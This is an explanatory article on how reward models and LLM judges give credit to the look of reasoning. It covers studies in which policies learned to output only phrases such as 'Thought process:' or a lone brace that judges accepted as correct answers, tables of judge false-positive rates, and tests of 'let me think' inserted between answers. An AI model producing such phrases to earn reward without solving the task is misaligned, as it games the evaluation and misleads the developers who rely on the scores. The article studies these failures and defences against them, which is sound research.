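# Credit for the appearance of reasoning in reward models and LLM judges

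## How automatic graders score text and what a reasoning marker is

An automatic grader is a program that scores text. AI developers use automatic graders to compare and train large language models, since a model in training writes far more than people could grade. Many of these graders are themselves language models. Developers train a reward model to score text, then use its scores to train another model. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade a text or choose between two. The term "evaluator" covers both reward models and LLM judges, and "policy" is the usual name for the model trained on an evaluator's scores.

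Phrases such as "let me think step by step" suggest careful thought. They often accompany real reasoning, but anyone can write them without it. If an evaluator gives credit for the phrase alone, a policy can learn to produce the phrase and skip the reasoning. That would be reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing better at what the developers wanted it to measure.

Suppose the question is why war broke out in 1914, and two answers open with the same sentence.

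- The argued answer: "The assassination in Sarajevo was the trigger, not the cause. Austria-Hungary's chief of staff had pressed for war on Serbia for years, and the alliances that drew in the other powers already existed. Another Balkan crisis could have started the same war."
- The bare answer: "The assassination in Sarajevo was the trigger, not the cause. A gunman shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June 1914. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia a month later, and most of the great powers of Europe soon joined in."

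Every sentence of the bare answer is true, but nothing after the first sentence supports the distinction between a trigger and a cause. A good grader should score the argued answer higher.

### From preferences to scores

Reward models became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

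The data for the middle step are pairs of answers to one prompt, one "chosen" and one "rejected". The reward model computes a number s for each answer, and the standard Bradley–Terry model turns the gap between two numbers into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

A score gap of zero gives each answer a 50% chance of winning. A gap of one gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance, and a gap of two about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the chosen answers in the data get a high probability of winning. Only the gaps affect these predictions, so adding ten points to every score would change none of them. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a reward model as a proxy learned from comparisons and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute measure.

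A preference label also doesn't record why annotators preferred an answer. If they prefer the argued answer to a third answer that lacks both the phrase and the argument, either difference could equally explain the label, and the reward model may learn to reward either one. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, attribute the rewarding of length or formatting to the usual training objective, which does not force a reward model to separate what makes an answer good from what merely tends to come with good answers. Nagl (2026), in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, cites studies in which human graders also gave higher grades to answers that were longer or used more legal jargon. Agreement with human graders is therefore evidence, but not proof, that an automatic score is valid.

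To set up an LLM judge, a developer writes a prompt with the task, the criteria and perhaps a few graded examples. The judge's parameters stay fixed, so it needs no preference data of its own. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three settings, in which the judge scores one answer, compares two, or ranks a longer list. The judge outputs text, so separate software usually extracts the number or verdict. A prompt for the 1914 question might request a grade from 1 to 10 for "how well the answer explains the causes of the war". Under that wording, a judge could still give credit to an answer that announces an explanation but doesn't provide one.

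### How a score trains a policy

In reinforcement learning the policy writes several answers to a prompt, the evaluator scores them, and the training algorithm makes the better-scored answers more probable and the others less so. One widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

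Training makes an answer with a positive advantage more likely. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can give a small bias as much effect as a large one. Suppose four answers are equally good, but two contain "the trigger, not the cause", and an evaluator gives those two 6.5 and the others 6. The mean is 6.25 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the advantages are +1 and −1. A bias of four points instead of half a point would give the same advantages. In real groups the answers also differ in quality, which weakens the effect, but a bias in a consistent direction adds up over many prompts. RLHF can also amplify small biases. Developers add a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, and when the penalty is weak, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), even a small gap between two scores can shift a large share of the policy's probability.

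Graders also differ in which part of a response they score. A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought, the reasoning that comes before or alongside its answer. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. If the question is when Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, "28 July 1914" earns the full reward whether the chain of thought before it is sound, muddled or empty. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a written solution. According to Lambert, its training labels commonly mark a step as correct, neutral or incorrect. Those labels can come from people or from automatic checks. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* that step scores still give the policy something to learn from when right final answers are rare.

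An outcome reward gives no credit for a phrase in the reasoning unless the phrase helps to reach the answer, but it gives full credit for a right answer reached through bad steps. A PRM can detect the bad steps, but to do so it has to score the wording of the reasoning, so a phrase can affect the score even when it doesn't help to reach the answer.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward model with a correctness check. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, credit the term to Tülu 3, a published training recipe, and the method's popularity to the model DeepSeek-R1. In the basic version, a program extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference, or runs generated code against tests. A string comparison may reject "0.5" when the reference is "1/2", so developers often use a language model to compare answers. *Reasoning over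 mathematical objects* (2026) reports that a strong model-based verifier matters most where answers are hard to check.

Replacing a rule-based checker with a language model changes which errors occur. A false positive is a wrong or empty answer that the evaluator accepts as correct, and the false positive rate is the share of such answers it accepts. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes a comparison on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while the language model accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Language models have also accepted a response consisting of a single colon, and one policy trained against such a judge ended up writing little except an opening phrase.

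### Reasoning markers

A reasoning marker is a word or phrase that signals thinking. Five kinds recur in the research on evaluators.

| Kind | Example | What it announces | What would back it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opener | "Let me think step by step" | An ordered line of thought | Steps that lead to the conclusion |
| Pause | "Wait", "Hmm" | Something needs a second look | A problem that the text then names |
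| Self-check | "Let me verify this" | A test of an earlier claim | A check that could have failed |
| Hedge | "Perhaps", "it seems likely" | Limited confidence | A reason for doubt, such as thin evidence |
| Distinction | "The trigger, not the cause" | A difference that is easy to miss | An argument that the difference holds |

The kinds of reasoning marker differ in how much they assert. "Let me think step by step" makes no claim about 1914. "The trigger, not the cause" is a thesis about the war that many historians would accept. A grader might reasonably give an answer a little credit for stating this thesis without arguing for it, but it would be wrong to give that answer the credit due to the argument.

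A reasoning marker is performed when the reasoning it indicates is missing. This can mean that the surrounding text doesn't contain that reasoning, as in the bare answer, or that no step in the model's processing corresponds to the marker.

Checking whether a written chain of thought reflects a model's internal reasoning requires access to the model. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers called probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal activations, and compared them with a second language model that saw only the written chain of thought. On questions that mostly need recall, the probes could predict the answer long before the text revealed it. The models kept writing as if they were still undecided, which the paper calls performative reasoning. On harder science questions the gap was much smaller, and backtracking or sudden insight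 appeared almost only in responses where the probes also registered a large change.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, instead altered numbers in a step or in the steps before it and measured how much the model's confidence in its original answer changed. They call steps with almost no effect decorative, and by their measure over 30% of the steps that the model Kimi-K2.6 wrote on mathematics problems were decorative. Some of these were self-checks. In one case, the text contained a correct self-check, but the model followed the corrupted numbers before it to a wrong answer. The two results are compatible, because a response can contain both a real change of mind and many decorative steps.

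In the 1914 case too, an argument can be sound on the page without having played any part in reaching the verdict. A model might settle on "trigger, not cause" because the formula is common in textbooks, and only afterwards write the three good sentences of the argued answer. An evaluator has only the page as input, so at best it can detect a marker that is empty on the page, and even a perfect grader of arguments would give full marks to a well-argued rationalisation.

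### Why a marker stops being evidence

A marker can be useful evidence of reasoning as long as nobody optimises for it. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all answers to the 1914 question contain a real argument, and that a phrase distinguishing trigger from cause appears in 60% of those answers but only 20% of the rest. An answer with the phrase then has a 75% chance of containing an argument, so it is reasonable for a hurried grader to give the phrase some credit. If training then rewards the phrase until every answer contains it, and the share of real arguments stays the same, that chance falls to 50% and the phrase carries no information about whether an answer contains an argument.

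This is an instance of Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes him, that a pattern found in data tends to break down once people use it "for control purposes". *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the causal variety of the law, which fits markers best. For example, long answers may tend to be good because informative writers produce both length and quality. Selecting for length then yields longer answers but not better ones, because length didn't cause the quality. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, add a reason why training drifts towards such features: they are easier to produce than better reasoning.

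Collapse is not inevitable. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) separates gaming, in which someone's response to a grader changes the prediction but not the real outcome, from improvement, which also makes the outcome better. A policy that learned to write distinctions might also learn to defend them if the evaluator scored defended distinctions higher than undefended ones.

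Whether the policy finds an undeserved reward also depends on how often it produces the trigger by chance and how reliably the trigger earns the reward. Gupta and Joshi describe controlled arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which both factors mattered. When the checker had a false positive tied to the word "python", the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. The policy did not exploit a false positive that fired only half the time.

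The problem arose decades ago in essay-scoring software. *Automated Scoring Using A Hybrid Feature Identification Technique* (Burstein, Kukich and colleagues, 1998) describes e-rater, an Educational Testing Service program that used cue words such as "in conclusion" and "perhaps" to find the arguments in an essay. The number of phrases signalling the development of an argument was among its most reliable predictors of human scores. *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001) studied how the program could fail, and later versions sent suspiciously repetitive essays to human raters. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) recounts how he and three students wrote a generator of nonsense essays, and e-rater gave 16 of 38 its top mark. Length probably helped, as 14 of the 16 had at least 950 words. Perelman also recalls that human readers at Brooklyn College spotted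 a batch of papers that repeated "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph.

### Two conditions and four tests

A sound evaluator must be invariant, meaning that its verdict stays the same when only the wording changes, and sensitive, meaning that its verdict changes when the substance does. Neither is enough alone, since a grader that gave every answer a 5 would be invariant but useless. Srivastava and colleagues build both conditions into training data. They rewrite an answer so that one real quality, such as factual accuracy, gets better or worse, and label the better version as preferred. They also pair two answers with an unrelated question and label them a tie, which should train the reward model to give each answer about a 50% chance of winning.

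To test the conditions, researchers use minimal pairs, two versions of a text that differ only in the feature under test. The argued and bare answers form a rough pair for testing sensitivity, since they have the same opening and similar length but only one contains the argument. To test invariance, researchers change the marker and keep the argument the same, which they can do in three ways. A further test involves training.

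- Insert the marker. The tester adds "let me think step by step" to an answer, or submits the phrase with no answer at all. A higher score shows that the phrase earns credit by itself. An awkward insertion can also lower a score for reasons of style.
- Delete the marker. The tester removes the phrase from an answer that already contained it. This uses natural text, but deleting a distinction also deletes a claim, so a modest drop for the argued answer would be no proof of bias.
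- Replace the marker with neutral text of equal length. "Was the trigger, not the cause" might become "took place on a Sunday morning". The swap separates credit for the marker from credit for extra words, which the other two edits leave mixed. It does not restore the lost claim.
- Train a policy on the score. The tester lets reinforcement learning run, then counts the markers and measures real quality by some independent means. If markers multiply and quality does not, the policy has found the weakness.

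The three edits take little compute and show what caused a change in score, but they cover only the phrases that the tester thought of. A training run takes much more compute but isn't limited to those phrases. It also exposes the evaluator to text that changes as the policy learns, and Gupta and Joshi suspect that tests on fixed texts understate how often a policy will find an error it can exploit. However, a marker may spread during training either because the evaluator rewards it directly or because it came along with answers that were better for other reasons.

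## Opening phrases accepted as correct answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a training run in which the policy stopped answering questions. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and the judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much larger model of the same family. The judge compared each response with a reference answer and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

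Early in the run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and stayed that short, despite a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. The researchers then gave the finished policy 5,000 new questions. It responded to 94% of them with only "Thought Process:" and to another 3% with only "Let's solve this problem step by step." Most of the other responses were variants of the second phrase. The judge marked about 90% of all the responses as correct, although it had been given the right answers. The section on step-by-step reward models describes a policy trained on step-by-step scores that also ended up writing a single opening sentence.

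### Ten responses without an answer

To find out whether other judges had the same fault, the researchers wrote ten responses that contain no answer. Four are a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six are "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and counterparts of "Solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each one as an answer to every question in five benchmarks. Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning cover general knowledge and science. GSM8K contains grade-school arithmetic, MATH harder school mathematics, and AIME problems from an American competition for strong students. Since none of the ten could be right, every acceptance was a false positive.

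The researchers prompted general-purpose judges to compare only the final answer with the reference, to output only YES or NO, and to choose NO if the solution was "unclear, incomplete, or ambiguous". Accepting "Thought process:" therefore goes against an explicit instruction. The researchers also tested Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM, three specialised judges that their developers had fine-tuned to compare answers with references. Each of these used its own prompt.

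| Judge | Average on Multi-subject | Average on all five benchmarks | Highest rate for one response on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 66.2% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0% | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 19.6% | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
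| General-Verifier | 4.6% | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.1% | 1.1% | 11.5% |

OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet almost never accepted an empty response on Multi-subject, but they did worse on mathematics. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted an empty response on 58% of MATH problems, and o1 accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." on 37% of GSM8K problems. General-Verifier had a low average, but on AIME it accepted "Thought process:" 87% of the time and the step-by-step sentence only 4% of the time. An average over several phrases can therefore hide a phrase that works nearly every time, and a policy in training needs only one such phrase to earn reward without solving the problem.

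### The opener against a blank

If a judge accepts a blank response, which contains no reasoning marker, as often as it accepts "Thought process:", the judge is failing on inputs with almost no text rather than giving credit for the phrase.

On Multi-subject, Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" as correct 67% of the time and a blank response 50% of the time. The rates were 73% and 77% for Llama-3-70B, and 29% and 9% for GPT-4o. Subtracting the blank rate attributes about 17 of Qwen's 67 points to the phrase, about 20 of GPT-4o's 29, and none of Llama's 73.

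These shares change from one benchmark to another. The next table gives averages over all five, with each benchmark counting equally.

| Judge | Blank | Colon | "Thought process:" | "Let's solve this problem step by step." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 87% | 87% | 83% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57% | 69% | 79% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 10% | 19% | 35% |
| o1 | 5% | 6% | 12% | 14% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 27% | 25% | 13% | 23% |

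Llama-3-70B accepted nearly anything, and "Thought process:" lowered its acceptance rate. Qwen2.5-72B accepted both openers more often than a blank, but a colon alone raised its acceptance rate about half as much as "Thought process:" did. The contrast was largest on AIME, where it accepted 18% of blanks, 49% of colons and 82% of "Thought process:" responses. Comparing the phrase only with a blank would attribute the full 64-point increase to the words, although a colon alone produces 31 points of it.

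GPT-4o accepted "Thought process:" more often than a blank response on Multi-subject, but less often on the other four benchmarks. It accepted the full step-by-step sentence more often than a blank on all five, by 11 to 18 points. o1 rarely accepted blanks, and accepted each opener at least twice as often. Claude 4 accepted blanks more often than either opener on average, so its errors mostly do not come from crediting an opening phrase.

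A longer response might also do better merely because it has more words, and the ten responses included no neutral phrase of equal length to rule this out. For a rough comparison, there are phrases from a later search, in which the researchers looked through about 1.5 million sentences and dictionary entries for text similar in meaning to the original openers and tried a few of the results on GPT-4o. Averaged over the five benchmarks, GPT-4o accepted "Thought experiment" 6% of the time, "mental process" 8% and "The solution" 7%, compared with 25% for "Solution:". Of the last two, only "Solution:" reads as a heading with a solution to follow. GPT-4o does seem to give credit for announcing a solution, beyond any credit for merely containing words.

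Most of the false positives in Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B would therefore occur without a reasoning marker, though a marker does increase Qwen's false positives. GPT-4o and o1 make far fewer errors, and reasoning markers account for a larger share of them.

### Why larger judges can do worse

Zhao and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5 and found that the 72B model accepted about five times as many empty responses as the 7B model, although larger models are usually better graders. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, had the lowest false positive rate, but it was useless as a judge because its verdicts on ordinary answers barely agreed with GPT-4o's. The rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

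They suggest that the mechanism changes with model size. The smallest model matches text literally and rejects anything that looks different. Slightly larger ones detect loose similarity and accept too many responses. Middle-sized ones compare the response with the reference carefully. The largest solve the question themselves, find that their own answer matches the reference, and output YES without properly using the response. The researchers had occasionally seen Claude 4 do this. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) studies a related failure in question answering, where a judge's own knowledge interferes with its use of the reference.

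One test is to remove the question from the prompt, which leaves the judge with nothing to solve. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the question but let the judge write out its reasoning five times and took the majority verdict. The results for Qwen2.5-72B, averaged over the ten responses, were as follows.

| Benchmark | Standard prompt | Question removed | Written reasoning and majority vote |
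|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject | 51.4% | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 34.5% |
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% | 95.5% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% | 81.0% |
| AIME | 54.0% | 0.0% | 38.1% |

The fall to almost zero in mathematics fits the account, but removing the question could also have helped for another reason. A judge that sees the question might notice that the reference is a plausible answer to it and output YES without solving anything. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B also improved, from 22% to 6% on MATH, though under this account it compares answers carefully and doesn't solve the problem. On NaturalReasoning, the large judge still accepted half of the empty responses even with the question removed.

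The differences between the ten responses are harder to explain. On AIME, under the standard prompt, Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Solution" 91% of the time and the word's Japanese counterpart 13% of the time. A judge that ignored the response and checked its own answer instead would accept both at about the same rate.

A judge that solves the problem when it can, and then approves its own answer, would have fewer false positives on harder problems. Judges that reasoned in writing fit this pattern. The false positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B fell from 96% on GSM8K to 81% on MATH and 38% on AIME, in order of difficulty, and that of Llama-3-8B fell from 78% to 43% and about 8%. When Llama-3-8B had to output a single word, its rates were 79%, 86% and 82%, with no decline on the harder benchmarks. A one-word verdict leaves little room for solving a competition problem, so self-solving is a more convincing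 explanation for judges that reason in writing than for those that produced the original results.

Written reasoning with voting was an unreliable defence. It lowered the overall acceptance rate of Qwen2.5-72B from 67% to 51% but raised that of Qwen2.5-7B from 13% to 40%. On GSM8K, the smaller judge's rate rose from 13% to 88%. The experiment changed the reasoning and the voting together, so it can't separate their effects. It also used ordinary models with a different prompt rather than judges trained to reason before they score, which a later section covers.

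The reference answer may contribute to these errors. In the standard prompt it comes directly after the response, so "Thought process:" is followed a line later by the correct answer, and a judge could mistake the reference for the end of the solution. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. Its trained judge accepted 11.5% of responses that lacked a final answer, and 15.7% in a setting that exposed the target answer more freely. Unlike a bare opening phrase, those responses could contain a full analysis that mentioned the right answer.

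A judge can accept an opening phrase even when the prompt omits the question and puts the reference before the response. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B such a prompt, and it accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of 471 mathematics problems. In the earlier study, the same model accepted the phrase on only 12% of MATH problems when the question was omitted. The later study used different problems and different instructions, which asked whether two answers were mathematically equivalent and let the judge write before giving its verdict. These differences might matter, but the cause is unknown. A false positive rate therefore applies to a particular combination of model and prompt.

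### Training a judge on first sentences

Zhao and colleagues also trained a judge to reject opening phrases as answers, starting from the 160,000 examples behind Multi-sub RM. Each example consists of a question, a reference answer, a response and a YES or NO label from Qwen2.5-72B, the judge that had failed in the training run.

1. They picked 20,000 of the questions at random and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write a step-by-step solution to each.
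2. They kept only the first sentence of each solution. A typical one begins "To solve the problem, we need to find" and then only names the quantities that the question asked for.
3. They labelled all 20,000 sentences NO. The sentences sound like the beginning of a solution, but they don't give an answer.
4. They added these to the original data and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, to predict the label.

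The two new judges accepted the ten test responses only 0.1% and 0.8% of the time on average, with worst cases of 2.9% and 5.4%, even though none of the ten was in the added data. They also kept their ability to grade ordinary answers. Five of the researchers labelled 500 responses by hand, and each judge's grades were compared with the majority label using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1. The 7-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o both scored 0.90, and the larger new judge scored 0.87.

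The added first sentences account for only part of the low final rates. Multi-sub RM, trained from the same 7-billion-parameter base model on the original 160,000 examples without those sentences, already averaged 1.1%. The base model averaged 12.6% before fine-tuning, though with a different prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning for verification, perhaps helped by the prompt, therefore removed most of the false acceptances. Adding the first sentences mainly reduced those that remained on NaturalReasoning, where Multi-sub RM still accepted "Thought process:" 11% of the time.

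Measuring agreement with human labels would not have revealed the fault. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.88 against the same human labels, about as well as the repaired judges, while accepting two thirds of empty responses. The human-labelled sample consisted of a model's normal attempts at the questions, which hardly ever stop after two words.

The repair covers only markers at the start of a solution. Its developers point out that signs of reflection, self-checking or backtracking can also appear in the middle or at the end, but left those for later work. Every added example was a single sentence, so the judges may have learned to reject short responses more than to look for missing reasoning. A long response full of "wait" and "let me verify this" with no valid argument would be a stricter test. Gupta and Joshi also note that the repaired judges were tested only on fixed responses, never with a policy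 in training.

Their survey describes a related defence that was tested in training. Li and colleagues searched for short strings that a judge would accept and fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Over ten runs, the mean number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the retrained judge prevented all eight collapses that had occurred across two datasets. Another search then found new strings that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. Training a judge to reject known phrases makes a collapse less likely, but a policy could still find others that the judge accepts.

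### Newer judges and what a policy finds

Two Qwen models released in 2026 no longer accept the opener "Thought process:" very often. Lyu and colleagues tested them on the same 471 problems, with a seeding phrase or symbol from each of 14 families of bad answer. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" 1.5% of the time and accepted almost none of the other bad answers. Qwen3.6-35B accepted the phrase 3.2% of the time, but it accepted a lone opening brace, "{", on 84.7% of problems, so it still fails badly on near-empty input. Both tests used only mathematics problems, and the researchers turned off Qwen3.6's written reasoning.

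A policy can also collapse to outputs that contain no phrase about thinking. Gupta and Joshi report that in the runs by Li and colleagues, before the repair, 5 of 10 policies collapsed on MATH, and 88% of the false positives were empty outputs. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found the weakness independently at about the same time as Zhao and colleagues, using patterns such as empty characters and garbled text. They fine-tuned a small judge to verify mathematics. It classified ordinary answers better than its base model did, but a policy learned to exploit it in training, which did not happen with the base model. A different kind of judge, trained to output a verdict directly, resisted the patterns and showed no hacking in training. The direct format can't fully explain this, because the general-purpose judges that accepted "Thought process:" also output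 one word.

As in the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a collapse also depends on how often the policy produces the trigger. Lyu and colleagues multiply that rate by the judge's acceptance rate to get what they call exposure:

exposure = (how often the policy produces the response) × (how often the judge accepts it)

The starting policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, almost never produced empty responses. Only 19 of 174,760 responses belonged to any of the 14 families, and policies trained from it without further preparation did not collapse within 300 steps. The researchers therefore added empty responses to the fine-tuning data at different frequencies before starting reinforcement learning. In all 12 runs of the main experiment that ended in exploitation, the policy first exploited the response it had seen most often in fine-tuning. That was also the response the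 judge accepted most often in only 6 of those runs.

In two further runs, the only planted openings were the brace, in 2% of the fine-tuning examples, and "Thought process:", in 1%. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted the brace 69% of the time and the phrase 86% of the time. In both runs the policy exploited the brace first, because it produced the brace about four times as often as the phrase. By the end of training the phrase had replaced the brace, because GRPO compares responses within a group. Once most of a group consists of braces, the average acceptance rate is near 69%, and a phrase accepted 86% of the time scores above average.

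Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems, where the judges accepted about a fifth of responses early in training. An accepted empty response received an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on these problems, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 on easy problems, where the judges accepted nearly two thirds of responses.

Models often begin a solution with "Let's solve this problem step by step." A policy that already writes this sentence only has to learn to stop after it, but it would rarely write a lone brace. An opener may therefore be easier for a policy to find than a symbol that the judge accepts just as often. This difference in exposure is only a plausible explanation for the original collapse, because that collapse occurred with a larger policy and a different training algorithm.

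## "Let me think" placed between two answers

The judges that accepted "Thought process:" compared one response with a reference answer. Other judges read two complete answers and pick the better one. In two 2025 papers, Qian Wang and coauthors tested whether such a judge changes its choice when a phrase like "wait, let me think" is placed between the answers. The phrase belongs to neither answer, so a sound judge would ignore it.

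### A preference for the later answer

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, arrived at the phrase while studying how the order of answers affects a judge's choice. They compared two reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller, related 70B model) with three ordinary ones (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3). Each model judged pairs of answers with a known human preference, once with the preferred answer first and once with it second. On the Emerton-DPO set, DeepSeek-R1 chose the preferred answer 60% of the time when it came first and 85% when it came second. For DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 39% and 93%. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 leaned towards the first answer instead.

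The researchers suspected that training caused the position bias. Reasoning models learn from texts that begin with long deliberation and end with an answer, so they might treat later text as more considered. To test this, the researchers put "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers and measured the bias again. The phrase moved verdicts towards the later answer, an effect they named superficial reflection bias. They published this result only for DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-V3 showed a similar pattern although it is not a reasoning model, which they attributed to training data shared within the DeepSeek family.

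### The THEATER benchmark

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Chain-of-Thought*, turned the finding into a benchmark called THEATER. It covers 17 models from DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI, including GPT-5, and eight sets of 100 questions. Four sets contain human preferences between answers. The other four contain exam questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology, each with the right answer and one randomly chosen wrong one.

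The researchers placed short phrases ("wait... wait", "Let me think" and "However, on second thought") between the two answers and always put the wrong answer second. They also wrote longer texts in favour of the wrong answer and placed these after both answers.

They used two measures. Accuracy is the share of right choices, and the other measure is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the insertion. The two can diverge. If a phrase moves ten verdicts from right to wrong and ten others from wrong to right, accuracy doesn't change, but only 80% of 100 verdicts stay the same. (The main text of the paper defines the second measure as a ratio of accuracies, but its figures don't fit that definition.)

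The table gives average accuracy before and after the insertion, with the three short phrases counting equally.

| Question set | Ordinary models: accuracy | Ordinary models: unchanged verdicts | Reasoning models: accuracy | Reasoning models: unchanged verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerton (preference) | 75% → 69% | 82% | 68% → 62% | 78% |
| Orca (preference) | 77% → 67% | 86% | 68% → 62% | 81% |
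| Python (preference) | 78% → 75% | 88% | 76% → 74% | 85% |
| Truthy (preference) | 65% → 56% | 65% | 63% → 57% | 55% |
| Mathematics | 86% → 83% | 90% | 81% → 79% | 87% |
| Chemistry | 78% → 71% | 73% | 76% → 72% | 68% |
| History | 88% → 85% | 92% | 79% → 76% | 88% |
| Psychology | 92% → 91% | 95% | 90% → 88% | 92% |

Wang, Fan and colleagues report drops on Truthy of 14% for ordinary models and 10% for reasoning models, and drops of 2% to 9% on the factual sets. Most of these figures are relative, so a fall from 65% to 56%, which is nine points, is reported as 14%. Some individual models dropped more, such as OpenAI's o1, which fell from 79% to 65% on the preference sets.

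The researchers conclude that reasoning models are more susceptible than ordinary models of similar size, but only one of THEATER's two measures supports this. Reasoning models changed more verdicts on all eight sets, while ordinary models lost more accuracy on seven of them. Reasoning judges were more robust in other tests, reported in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) and *Reasoning Model Is Superior LLM-Judge, Yet Suffers from Biases* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

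Reasoning models must therefore have changed more verdicts in both directions. In a separate test of "let me think" on history questions, the accuracy of o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, fell from 77% to 67%, and 62% of its verdicts stayed the same. That implies that about 24 per 100 verdicts changed from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right, and a pull towards the wrong second answer can't explain the changes from wrong to right.

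Chance might explain these changes. In the earlier study, Wang, Lou and colleagues ran their judges at a temperature of 0.7, at which a model can give different outputs for the same prompt. A long chain of thought leaves more room for two runs to diverge. If the THEATER judges ran at a similar setting, some of their verdicts would have changed without any phrase. Shi, Ma and colleagues measure repetition stability in *Judging the Judges* for this reason, but THEATER has no repeat run without the phrase for comparison. The history figures for o1 also can't both describe the same 100 questions, because its accuracy fell by six points while only 4% of its verdicts changed.

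### Which answer comes second

The wrong answer always comes second in the short-phrase test, so accuracy is how often the judge picks the first answer. Any position bias will therefore look like good or bad judgement. On Truthy, o1-mini scored between 97% and 99% with the phrases in place, while no other reasoning model scored above 78%. A judge that picked the first answer almost every time, without reading either, would score just as well.

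Baseline accuracy also varies between studies. In a pilot on Truthy, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 49% to 37% when the phrase appeared before the wrong second answer. Wang, Lou and colleagues had earlier measured 73% without a phrase, using the same model, question set and order. The 24-point difference between the baselines is twice the 12-point drop in the pilot.

A phrase might also favour the second answer, for several reasons. The judge may give that answer credit for the thought that seems to precede it. Any interruption might have the same effect, whatever its wording. Or the judge may treat the phrase as a ragged end to the first answer and mark that answer down. In one published example, "However, on the second thought." comes directly after the last sentence of the first answer. This phrase also suggests that the writer is about to withdraw what came before. On Emerton and Chemistry,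 it lowered accuracy more than the other two phrases did, for both kinds of model.

Two controls would help separate these explanations. One keeps the phrase and moves the right answer to second place. The other keeps the wrong answer second and replaces the phrase with neutral text of equal length, such as "the next answer is printed below".

| Explanation | Phrase kept, right answer second | Neutral text, wrong answer second |
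|---|---|---|
| The judge credits the later answer with thought | Accuracy rises | No change |
| Any interruption helps the later answer or spoils the earlier one | Accuracy rises | Accuracy falls |
| Any interruption makes verdicts more random | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |

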